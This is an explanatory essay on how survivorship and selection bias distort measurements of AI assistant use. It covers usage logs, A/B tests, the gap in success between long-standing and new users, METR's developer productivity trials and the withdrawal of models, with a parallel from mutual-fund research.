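Deletions can change usage data for earlier periods. For an earlier release of its data on individual use, OpenAI removed deleted conversations, messages from people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and everything from deactivated or banned accounts. Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons. But if the company applies them when it draws the sample, closing an account in 2025 also removes that person's 2024 messages, so the data for past years increasingly comes from people who stayed.

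Selection also affects users' ratings. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations go well, and users rate 1% of the good ones and 6% of the bad ones. The company receives 8 positive ratings and 12 negative ones, so the approval rate is 40% even though 80% of conversations went well. If satisfied users were more likely to leave ratings, the approval rate would be too high instead.

Separate satisfaction surveys do not solve this. Only 100 people answered the Scout survey, which was conducted before the July launch. Yeh and colleagues did not link the answers to the usage logs, so it is unclear whether the respondents were mainly heavy users. Intensive use is also not a reliable sign that someone will stay. The 20% of users with the most tasks per active day ran 59% of all tasks, but 12% of this group used Scout on only one day.

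### A public dataset of unusual users

Few outside researchers can see company logs, so many rely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators offered free access to the models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, in return for permission to share the conversations. Researchers have used the collection to study how people use AI, to train models and to build tests.

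Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They grouped 11,905 Copilot users by how many days they used it over six months, and had a language model label the purpose and subject of each conversation. They calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sources, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

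| Copilot users compared with WildChat | Difference in purpose | Difference in subject |
|---|---|---|
| Active on 1–10 days | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Active on 26 days or more | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat conversations are more like those of Copilot's most active users, but still differ from them considerably. Even WildChat's occasional users differ from Copilot's. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Most people use Copilot on only a few days, so a test built from WildChat may be a poor measure of how well an assistant serves them.

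WildChat is an even weaker guide to how long people keep using AI. It has no user accounts, so Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each scrambled internet address as a person. Someone who chats at home and at work may look like two people who both left early, while several colleagues on one network may look like a single heavy user. The researchers removed addresses that were probably shared, but the remaining 1.83 million averaged only 1.4 conversations each. They also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards because the later data contained so many templated prompts, apparently from automated programs.

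The average across all users can shift even when individuals barely change their habits. In the Copilot logs, individual users changed little over the six months, but the averages shifted as new people with different habits arrived.

### Checks in online experiments

Companies often evaluate a new feature with an A/B test, giving it to randomly selected users and comparing them with the rest. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but a short test still over-represents frequent users. A one-week test will include everyone who opens an assistant every day, while someone who opens it on one random day a month has a 23% chance of being included.

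With 500 daily users and 500 occasional users, the test would include about 617 people, 81% of them daily users. If the feature improves results by 10% for daily users and does nothing for the others, the test shows a gain of 8.1%, although the average gain across all 1,000 is 5%. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that heavy users can account for much of the difference between the effect measured in a short test and the effect after launch, and proposes a re-sampling method to adjust for it. Any such adjustment has to assume that the occasional users who appeared in the test resemble those who didn't.

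Another check compares the sizes of the groups. If a company assigns users evenly to two versions but gets data from noticeably more users of one, it has a sample ratio mismatch. For example, it might assign 50,000 people to each version and later find records for all 50,000 on the old version but only 48,800 on the new one. If both versions were equally likely to produce a record, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly once in 7,000 tests. The new version may be crashing before it can send any data, in which case the people it served worst are missing from the results. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists lost telemetry, faulty assignment and data processing errors among the causes of such mismatches.

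*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends checking first-time and returning users separately to help explain a mismatch in user numbers between versions. If the numbers match among first-time users but not among returning ones, the random assignment probably worked and one version may be bringing more people back. Comparing only returning users would then be misleading.

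*Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) suggests avoiding this problem by analyzing everyone who reached the point just before the two versions diverge, even if the new feature then failed to load for them. The feature cannot have influenced who got that far, so the groups remain comparable. This analysis estimates the intention-to-treat effect for those users.

Equal numbers of remaining users do not prove that the groups are still comparable. If one version drives away 1,000 beginners and the other drives away 1,000 experts, the counts still match, but the first group now has a larger share of experts than the second.

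### What a usage report should disclose

Readers can judge how far these problems affect a result only if they know how the researchers or the company arrived at the sample. A report on AI use should state:

- how many people had access, how many tried the tool and how many the analysis includes, with a reason for each exclusion;
- the date at which someone became a "user" or "non-user", and whether that label depends on anything they did later;
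- what counts as active, how the analysis treats gaps in use, and whether people who leave count as zero or drop out of the average;
- the number of people behind each retention figure, and when they started;
- which products, plans and AI models the data cover, and whether a user means a person, an account, a device or an internet address;
- what happens to deleted conversations and closed accounts, including their earlier activity;
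- how many people the company asked for ratings or survey answers, how many replied, and how their use compares with everyone else's;
- results for occasional and frequent users separately, with the size of each group;
- for experiments, the number of people assigned to each version and the number who appear in the results.

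## Do people get better at using AI, or do the unsuccessful leave?

People who have used an AI assistant for a long time tend to get better results from it than newcomers do. They may have learned how to use it, but they may also have been good at it from the start, while the people who were bad at it gave up. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using only logs of active users, because average success rises with time since sign-up in both cases.

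### The gap between old and new users

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) examined conversations people had with Claude between 5 and 12 February 2026. It put users who had signed up at least six months earlier in a high-tenure group and the rest in a low-tenure group. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

Conversations in the high-tenure group were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. These users might have brought easier requests, so Anthropic also compared the groups within narrowly defined tasks, such as analysing and valuing specific companies. The gap fell to about 3 points, but was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the Claude model, the type of use (work, personal or coursework) and the user's country.

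The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this as evidence that getting good results from AI is a skill that improves with practice. Anthropic more cautiously called the gap consistent with learning by doing, and said that survivorship bias or differences between early and late adopters could also explain it. It acknowledged that its data don't include people who signed up a year earlier and no longer use Claude.

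Some of the other differences between old and new users look more like selection than learning. The years of schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost one for each year since sign-up. A year of using Claude might lead people to bring it more demanding work, but it seems unlikely to change their writing that much. Users making requests about AI research and startup fundraising had some of the highest average tenures, while those making requests about haikus and party food had some of the lowest. Anthropic also notes that sign-ups increased from around February and brought in more casual users, who would all have been in the low-tenure group.

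The measure of success also matters, because a transcript does not show what happened after the session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, on a loose and a strict measure. The model rated 77% of sessions with apparent novices as at least partly successful, compared with 91–92% of sessions with users of intermediate or greater expertise. The strict measure also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation, and the figures fell to 15% and 28–33%. The more expert sessions therefore succeeded about twice as often as the novice sessions on the strict measure, but only about a fifth more often on the loose one. The model rated expertise separately in each session, so these results do not show whether anyone's expertise grew.

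### What the controls cannot fix

Controlling for task, model and country adjusts for differences between the conversations in the sample, but the sample still lacks the conversations that former users would have had if they had stayed.

Suppose two people sign up in August and both ask Claude to value companies. One explains the problem clearly, gets useful answers and stays. The other writes vague requests, gets poor answers and gives up in November. By February, only the first is in the high-tenure group, while the low-tenure group includes newcomers of both kinds. The high-tenure group then does better on the same task, with the same model and in the same country, even if nobody has learned anything.

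The controls would solve this problem if leaving had nothing to do with ability among people with the same task, model and country. This is a version of the missing-at-random assumption, and it is hard to believe here because skill at explaining a problem affects the result directly and none of the controls measures it. Anthropic says its regressions rule out simple alternatives, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of task. They do, but they don't rule out the possibility that less able users are more likely to leave.

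Some evidence suggests that the people who struggle are the ones who leave. Anthropic found that apparent novices abandoned 19% of the Claude Code sessions in which they ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. The analysis did not track whether these novices also tended to stop using the tool. If they did, the remaining users would look more expert every month.

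The controls may also remove some real learning. Part of the skill of using an assistant is knowing which tasks to give it, and a comparison within tasks does not measure improvement in that choice. The controls could also be too coarse. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If experienced users bring longer versions of the same task, the comparison understates how much better they are. The absence of former users probably inflates the 4-point gap, but these other problems could shrink it, so the gap is not a safe upper limit on learning.

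### Separating learning from selection

With records of everyone's first sessions, an analyst can split the rise in average success into two parts. Let A be the initial average for everyone who started, B the initial average for the people who later turned out to stay, and C the later average for those same people. Then

C − A = (C − B) + (B − A).

The first part, C − B, is the survivors' own change. The second, B − A, is how much more successful the survivors already were at the start than the whole starting group. Like the error in the first section's example, B − A equals the covariance between initial success and staying, divided by the share who stay.

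Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant. Half of them succeed 80% of the time, the other half succeed 60% of the time, and none of them improves. Each month, 95% of the stronger users and 80% of the weaker ones stay.

| Months since sign-up | Stronger users left | Weaker users left | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 429 | 256 | 72.5% |
| 6 | 368 | 131 | 74.7% |
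| 12 | 270 | 34 | 77.7% |

After six months, average success has risen by 4.7 points. The users who remain have the same success rate as when they started, so the whole rise comes from selection. The rise slows over time because fewer weak users are left to drop out, which makes it look as if people are mastering a skill.

Anthropic compared newer and longer-term users in a single week instead of following one group over time. If 1,000 people like these had joined every month for three years, and all active users had the same number of conversations, those who joined at least six months ago would succeed about 78% of the time and newer users about 72%. This 6-point gap is slightly larger than the one Anthropic found before adding controls. The retention rates are invented, so the example shows only that selection could produce a gap of this size.

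*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern on Reddit. Among active users, the average number of posts per month rose with time since the first post, which suggested that people posted more the longer they stayed. But when the researchers separated users by the year they joined and how long they lasted, they found that people were about as active at the start as they would ever be. The average rose because less active users left early.

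The same study shows that a changing population can hide individual change as well as imitate it. The average Reddit comment got shorter over the years because later cohorts wrote shorter comments. Yet within every yearly cohort, the comments of users who stayed grew longer after an initial drop. Departures probably don't explain this growth, because the users who stayed longest tended to write shorter comments than those who left.

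Even among people who stay, a change in success rate can reflect who returned as well as what they learned. Suppose everyone succeeds in 70% of sessions, luck alone decides which ones, and nobody improves. Suppose also that 53% return after a successful first session and 10% after a failed one, as with errors in the research assistant Asta. Of the people who return, 92.5% will have succeeded the first time but only 70% will succeed the second time, so they will seem to have got much worse. Averaging initial success over many sessions reduces this problem because luck then matters less.

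The opposite error occurs if people stay because they are improving. The gains of those who stay, measured from their own starting points, then overstate what the average person who started would have gained.

### Following the same people

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users over time. They had no record of when people first used Copilot, so they excluded anyone active between January and March 2024 and treated those who appeared from April to September as new. They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. Because they compared each person only with themselves, new arrivals cannot produce a change.

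Task completion rose by between 0 and 2%, and messages became 6–10% more complex, as measured by sentence length. Over the same six months, the average across all Copilot users changed about three times as much. Differences between people who used Copilot on few days and those who used it on many days were about ten times larger, and most of this gap was already present in their early conversations.

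Hicke and Tomlinson checked whether new arrivals explained the change in the overall average by looking at people active on only one to four days, who had little time to learn. Within this group, people who started later in the year differed from those who started earlier in ways that matched the overall trend, which included rising task completion. Later arrivals to Copilot therefore seem to have been more successful, whereas later arrivals to Claude were more casual users. Comparing old and new users in one week would have tended to understate learning at Copilot and overstate it at Claude.

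*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), a study of WildChat, also found that people who stay differ from the start. Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of request, about two in every three sessions, but settled on two to four ways of phrasing them within about five sessions. People whose phrasing varied more in their first few sessions went on to use the service for longer. The researchers measured variety in the first three to five sessions and predicted only how long people stayed after that, which avoids immortal time bias. They excluded anyone with three or fewer sessions, so the study cannot show how the earliest leavers differed.

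Rapid early learning would also be hard to see in the Copilot results. If a person used Copilot on 40 days and their success rate rose from 60% to 70% after the second day, the first quarter would include two days at 60% and eight at 70%, for an average of 68%. The last quarter would average 70%, so a 10-point improvement would appear as a 2-point one. Averaging would hide less of the improvement for people active on four to ten days, whose quarters last one to three days, but their completion rates did not rise much either.

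Hicke and Tomlinson excluded people active on fewer than four days from these comparisons because so few days could not be divided into quarters. Most Copilot users are active on only a few days, and those who gave up after a bad start are probably among them. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who come close to staying but leave.

The completion labels are another weakness. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled whether each task was complete. Hicke and Tomlinson both labelled the same 300 WildChat conversations without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with each other on 62%, and the model's labels matched one's on 52% and the other's on 39%. That sample contained equal numbers of each label, so it over-represented unusual cases. After correcting for this, they estimate that they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of WildChat conversations. Many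 of the "incomplete" conversations had no task to complete, such as one where the user only said "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the user's task was.

Random labelling errors make real improvements look smaller. If the model correctly labels 80% of both complete and incomplete conversations, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 6. But such errors would shrink the differences between light and heavy users in the same proportion, so they can't explain why those differences were so much larger than the changes within users.

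The age of the data may matter more. At the start of the period, 62% of Copilot conversations were simple factual look-ups, which leave little room for skill. Today's assistants carry out long tasks that users have to specify and check. In the Claude Code data, a prompt set off about 5 actions in a typical novice session and about 12 in an expert one. People may have more to learn from using such tools than they did from asking Copilot for facts in 2024.

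### Tenure, calendar time and cohort

Learning would be hard to measure even if nobody ever left. A person's success may depend on tenure, on the calendar date (because companies release better models) and on when they signed up (because early adopters differ from later ones). These are not three independent quantities, since

tenure = calendar date − sign-up date.

Any two of them determine the third, so one cannot vary while the other two stay fixed. Researchers who study ageing have the same difficulty with age, period and birth cohort.

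Suppose success rises by 1 point a month within every cohort. Suppose also that, on any given day, people who signed up a month earlier than others are 0.5 points more successful. At least three explanations fit these facts exactly:

| Explanation | One more month of tenure | One month later in the calendar | Signing up one month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn, and newer users start out better | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
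| Models improve, and newer users are worse | 0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| People learn and models improve | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

All three rows predict the same success rate for every cohort in every month. The predictions stay the same if we add any amount to the effect of tenure, subtract it from the effect of the date, and add it to the effect of signing up later. As *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* emphasises, neither collecting more observations nor following several cohorts over time solves this problem.

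*Learning curves* covers a single week, so the calendar date is nearly the same for everyone. But people with longer tenure also signed up earlier, so the gap between them and newer users combines learning with differences between cohorts. Following the same people over time removes fixed differences between them, but other things change as they learn. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. In that period, the tools were also improving and the employees were gaining experience in their jobs.

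Statistical methods cannot solve this problem without outside information. Bell (2019), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, warns that supposed solutions that seem to avoid strong assumptions actually make hidden ones. For example, an analyst who leaves sign-up date out of a model assumes that early and late adopters are equally capable.

Only the steady trends are impossible to separate. If everyone's success jumps on the day a company releases a new model, no matter how long they have been users, the release is the likely cause. If every cohort improves sharply in its first five sessions, no matter when it joined, learning is more plausible, though researchers still have to rule out the possibility that weak users left. Model releases and learning can also interact. In WildChat, Zhu and colleagues found that people began to vary their phrasing again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

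### Data that would distinguish learning from selection

A company that still has its old logs could use them to test for selection. Anthropic could take everyone who signed up in August 2025 and measure their success in their first week. If the people still active in February were already 4 points ahead of the whole group in that first week, selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one Anthropic reported. If they were no better than the rest, selection on initial ability would be a poor explanation. For the next report in the series, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and linked up to 20 sessions to each survey respondent, so it can connect one person's sessions.

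Researchers can also show how much a trend depends on changing membership by plotting it twice, once for everyone and once for people present nearly throughout. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) does this for students who used a chatbot during a university course, limiting the second set of curves to students observed on at least six of the seven assignments. If only the curve for everyone rises, the cause is probably a change in who is present. If both rise, the students who stayed changed, but those who left might not have improved in the same way.

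To measure skill itself, researchers would have to give people comparable tasks at the start and again later, with the same version of the assistant both times. Otherwise, the effect of a better model or an easier task could be mistaken for learning. Graders should not know how experienced each user is, and they should judge the results against evidence such as whether a program runs. The first test should come before or during the first session, since habits may form within days.

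The strongest design would randomise when people start. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people who have never used the assistant, give a random half of them access immediately and the other half three months later, and test everyone on the day the second group gets access. Because both groups would come from the same pool of recruits and use the same model in the test, a gap between them would reflect the effect of three months' access, not cohort differences or better models. The test would have to include people in the first group who had stopped using the assistant, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem.

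## What happens to an experiment when people refuse to work without AI?

A randomised trial avoids many of the problems of comparing old users with new ones, because chance decides when people use AI. But it needs some work done without AI for comparison, and people who have come to depend on an assistant may refuse to do any. METR had this problem when it repeated a trial with software developers only a few months later.

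### The two trials

The first trial involved 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. If they could, they were free to use any AI tool they liked, or none. They reported how long they spent on each task, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

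Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI from the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for some tasks being harder than others, which makes the estimate more precise.

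The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results and their reasons for distrusting them in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
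| Early 2025, everyone | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The early-2025 result is now mainly of historical interest, since most developers were using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet on code they knew unusually well. The first two rows differ by 37 percentage points in under a year, but the first row includes six people who did not take part again. Recalculating the early result for only the ten who returned would make the comparison fairer. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, and they overlap so much that the returning developers may have gained no more than the new ones.

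### Losses before the coin flip

The refusals and the withheld tasks came before random assignment, so the comparison is still fair for the tasks that developers submitted. But the trial estimates the effect of AI only on work that developers were willing to do without it, which may differ from the effect on all their work.

One developer from the first trial was torn when invited to join the second, wanting to help but saying, "I really like using AI!" Sceptics had no equivalent reason to refuse, because developers were free not to use AI even when the coin flip allowed it. The refusals therefore probably came mainly from developers who were keen on AI. If those developers save more time with AI than others do, the trial understates the average saving among the developers METR hoped to study.

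Withheld tasks probably bias the estimate in the same direction. A developer in the second trial told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. If those figures are right, AI saves 90% of the time on such tasks, and the results include none of that saving.

Suppose AI saved 10% of the time on the recorded tasks, and developers withheld 30% of all their tasks. If every task takes equally long without AI, the overall saving is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × h, where h is the saving on the withheld tasks.

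| Saving on withheld tasks | Overall saving |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22% |
| 10%, the same as on recorded tasks | 10% |
| None | 7% |
| AI makes them take 20% longer | 1% |

The trial's data would be identical in all four rows. If withheld tasks also tend to be long, they affect the overall saving more. In the first row, if the withheld tasks took three times as long as the others when both were done without AI, the overall saving would be 32.5%.

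This example assumes that 30% of tasks are missing. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, and the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of all tasks would be missing. Even if AI saved half the time on those tasks, the overall saving would be 14%. METR thinks that the selection affects a minority of both developers and tasks, but that the missing developers may include the most active users of AI.

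METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably increased both kinds of loss. A developer who wants at least $100 an hour to do tedious work by hand would accept the old rate and refuse the new one. This effect makes the estimated saving too low. But lower pay may also have put off senior developers with better-paid work. If AI helps them less, their absence makes the estimate too high, so the overall direction of the bias is uncertain. The pay cut also makes it harder to attribute the rise in refusals to better AI tools. Interviews and surveys led METR to believe that developers' growing expectations of AI were the main cause.

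### Losses after the coin flip

Unfinished tasks are a more serious threat to the comparison because developers already know whether they can use AI when they decide to stop. Some developers in the second trial left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. If those were the longest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is.

Suppose each condition has ten tasks. Without AI, eight take 2 hours and two take 10 hours, for an average of 3.6 hours. AI shortens every task by 20%, so the average with AI is 2.88 hours. If developers abandon the two long tasks when they can't use AI, the recorded average without AI falls to 2 hours. AI then appears to make tasks take 44% longer.

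Adjusting for forecasts would correct this if developers had known in advance which tasks would be long, but not if they had expected the two long tasks to take 2 hours each. In the first trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times without AI was 0.59, so the forecasts accounted for only about a third of the variation in actual times.

Unfinished tasks were less of a concern in that trial. Developers failed to complete 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, and among developers who had no such failures, AI still made tasks take 21% longer. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard, but told the researchers that the ban on AI was not the reason.

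In the second trial, one developer finished no tasks without AI, so this person's times with AI can only be compared with other people's times without it. If the developer usually finishes faster or slower than forecast, that difference will be mistaken for an effect of AI. Leaving the developer out would solve this, but it would also remove someone who may have been among the keenest users of AI.

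Researchers could record how long developers work on a task before giving up, then use survival analysis to treat the task as censored instead of leaving it out. This would reveal little about tasks that developers never started.

Even the times for finished tasks have become less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting all the waiting time overstates how long the task took with AI, while leaving out the time spent checking on the agent understates it. Some also said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time might not have been done equally well.

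### Is the estimated saving too low?

METR concludes that bias probably makes its late-2025 estimate a lower bound on the true productivity effect. The estimate could still be off by chance. Even without bias, the intervals are compatible with AI making tasks take up to 9% longer.

The claim holds only if AI saves more time on the tasks developers withheld than on the others. They chose which tasks to withhold based on how much time they expected AI to save, but developers in the first trial forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%, and it slowed them down.

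Yet the same developers were fairly good at judging which tasks AI would help with most. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time developers expected AI to save. AI did not slow developers down in the top group, where they expected to save at least 33% of their time. It slowed them down in the middle group and slowed them down more in the bottom group.

This ranking supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, because if developers withhold the tasks they rank highest, the remaining ones will understate the average saving. The size of the bias is harder to judge. Even tasks with high forecasts showed no clear saving, so a developer's belief that AI would halve the time on a withheld task is weak evidence that it would. The ranking is also uncertain, since Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

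An independent reanalysis of the late-2025 data, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a similar but weaker pattern. It estimated a saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate how uncertain the estimates were.

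If the withheld tasks were like the 12% group and made up 30% of the total, they would raise the overall saving only from 6% to about 8%. The true figure would be much higher only if AI saved more on the withheld tasks than on even the most promising tasks that developers submitted. This is possible, since developers have more reason to withhold a task that would take 20 hours by hand than one that would take three.

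TFD also tried a deliberately generous adjustment that assumed half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assigned the missing developers the 25% saving estimated for the most successful person in the trial, and added the 7-point difference between the two groups of tasks to the saving on the missing tasks. The result was an overall saving of about 20%. TFD does not present this as a best guess, and the data cannot show whether the missing developers save more than anyone who took part.

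People may also withhold tasks for reasons other than speed. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers withhold tasks because doing them by hand is tedious, AI might save a lot of effort on those tasks but little time.

### Which tasks should count?

The size of the bias also depends on which tasks the estimate is meant to cover. METR (2026) distinguishes "old" tasks, the mix people would do without AI, from "new" tasks, the mix they choose with it. In one example, a person divides the day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and changing code. A code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. AI makes the old mix 1.67 times as fast and the new mix, which contains many more code changes, 3 times as fast. The value of the day's output rises by a factor of 2.24, given METR's assumption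 about how the person values the two kinds of work.

The developer who withheld 20-hour tasks might never have done them by hand. If so, counting 18 hours saved on each would overstate what AI added. The trial's estimate could therefore be far below the time saved on everything developers now do, but much closer to the gain in value. METR notes that its ordering of the three measures assumes people know where AI helps them, and that the order could reverse if they are wrong.

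Becker and colleagues point out that if developers' skills decline as they rely on AI, a trial could measure a growing speedup because people had become slower without AI, even if they had not become faster with it. Those who refuse to work without AI may be the most affected by this decline. Including them would show how much they would lose without the tools today, rather than how much AI has improved their work since they started using it.

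### Evidence from outside the trials

METR's later evidence comes mainly from surveys and records of output, which probably overstate the benefits. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied (METR, 2026), so enthusiasts, who were under-represented in the trial, may be over-represented in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

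Records of output have a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used language models to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI. It treats the implied time saving as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

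METR then spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that well-defined tasks were progressing at roughly twice the previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment also concerns how fast the company's models improve, so it cannot show how much time a developer saves on a task.

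Averaging these results with the trial's would not cancel out their opposite biases, because they concern different people, tools and outcomes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools have also changed quickly. A new trial would need a design that people will still agree to join.

### Redesigning the trial

METR has proposed several changes, including giving every participant a fixed task, with or without AI, so that nobody can withhold the tasks they least want to do by hand. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites a lab experiment of this kind in which developers finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues argue that the task, a very basic web server, is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the material that AI models learn from. Fixed tasks still involve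 selection, because the researchers choose them. They also make it hard to study people working on code they have known for years. Participants could still leave when they learn that they can't use AI, but researchers would at least know which task was missing.

Shorter, more intensive trials might persuade more people to take part, since they would give up AI for a few days instead of several months. Developers could still work on their own projects, which makes the results more realistic than those from a fixed task. However, such short trials would miss long tasks and could not show whether the benefits of AI grow with experience.

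Higher pay could be combined with any of these designs, but it becomes expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without costs $300 in one condition and $3,000 in the other. Researchers could also use pay to help measure the selection problem, by randomly offering developers $50, $100 or $150 an hour and comparing the results. If higher pay brought in more of the reluctant developers and more of their tasks, and the estimated time saving also rose, this would support METR's view that refusals make the estimate too low.

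Another option is to randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. However, METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since they would risk losing AI for all their work instead of half. Developers with AI might also choose different tasks from developers without it, which would make comparisons of time per task misleading.

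Large field experiments have therefore tended to count finished work. *From Determinism to Delegation* describes three, covering 4,867 developers, that together found a 26% increase in completed tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports mixed results from such experiments, some of which found no significant change in the number of accepted code contributions. These counts can rise without any gain in productivity if developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

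Randomising developers is also less precise than randomising tasks, because one developer's task times tend to be similar. If lasting differences between developers account for a tenth of the variation in task times, 800 tasks split among 57 developers, or about 14 each, would provide only as much information as about 350 independent tasks. The loss may be smaller in practice, since Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained little once they had taken the forecasts into account.

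A trial could also keep METR's original method but randomly forbid AI on one task in ten instead of one in two. Developers would then risk less by submitting a task they would hate to do by hand. The tasks done with and without AI would remain comparable, but with 800 tasks the standard error would be about two-thirds larger, because only 80 would be done without AI. Developers could also list the tasks they still want to withhold, with a reason and a forecast of the time AI would save on each. METR would then know how many tasks were missing, though not how much time AI would actually have saved on them.

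## How does withdrawing a model change the record?

Researchers can choose a trial's tasks and pay, but the company that makes the AI model decides how long it stays available. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, examined 141 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral and found a median service life of 16 months. A two-year study that starts the day a model is released will usually outlast the model.

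When a model is withdrawn, its results drop out of the current average, its users may leave the study, and anyone who continues has to use a different model.

Suppose three models have equal numbers of users, whose work scores 50, 60 and 70 on average, for an overall average of 60. If the company withdraws the lowest-scoring model and its users leave, the average rises to 65, although no model has improved and nobody is doing better work. If those users move to the middle model instead, the result depends on why their work scored 50.

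| What the weakest model's users do | Overall average afterwards | Middle model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 65 | 60 |
| Move to the middle model and score 60 | 63.3 | 60 |
| Move to the middle model and still score 50 | 60 | 55 |

In the last row, the low scores came from harder tasks or less skilled users, not from the model. The middle model then appears to get worse because these users have moved to it.

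Replacing a model during a trial also changes what the trial measures. Suppose a six-month trial gives a random half of its participants an assistant that raises their output by 4%, and after three months the company replaces it with one that raises output by 10%. The comparison with the control group is still fair, but the six-month average of 7% is not the effect of either model.

### The parallel with mutual funds

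Investment researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A mutual fund that does badly may close or merge into another, and some databases then omit its past returns. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) describes a Morningstar product that reported performance back to 1976, but only for funds that still existed at the end of the period.

*Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) measured the bias by tracking all the funds that existed at the end of 1976, using merger terms to calculate investors' returns when a fund merged. A later paper by the same researchers, *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001), reports that leaving out the vanished funds inflated average performance by 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on sample length. This is a large error for funds. After adjustment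 for risk, the survivors in their sample trailed the market by about 0.1% a year and the vanished funds by 2.9%. The bias can therefore make funds appear to beat the market when on average they trail it.

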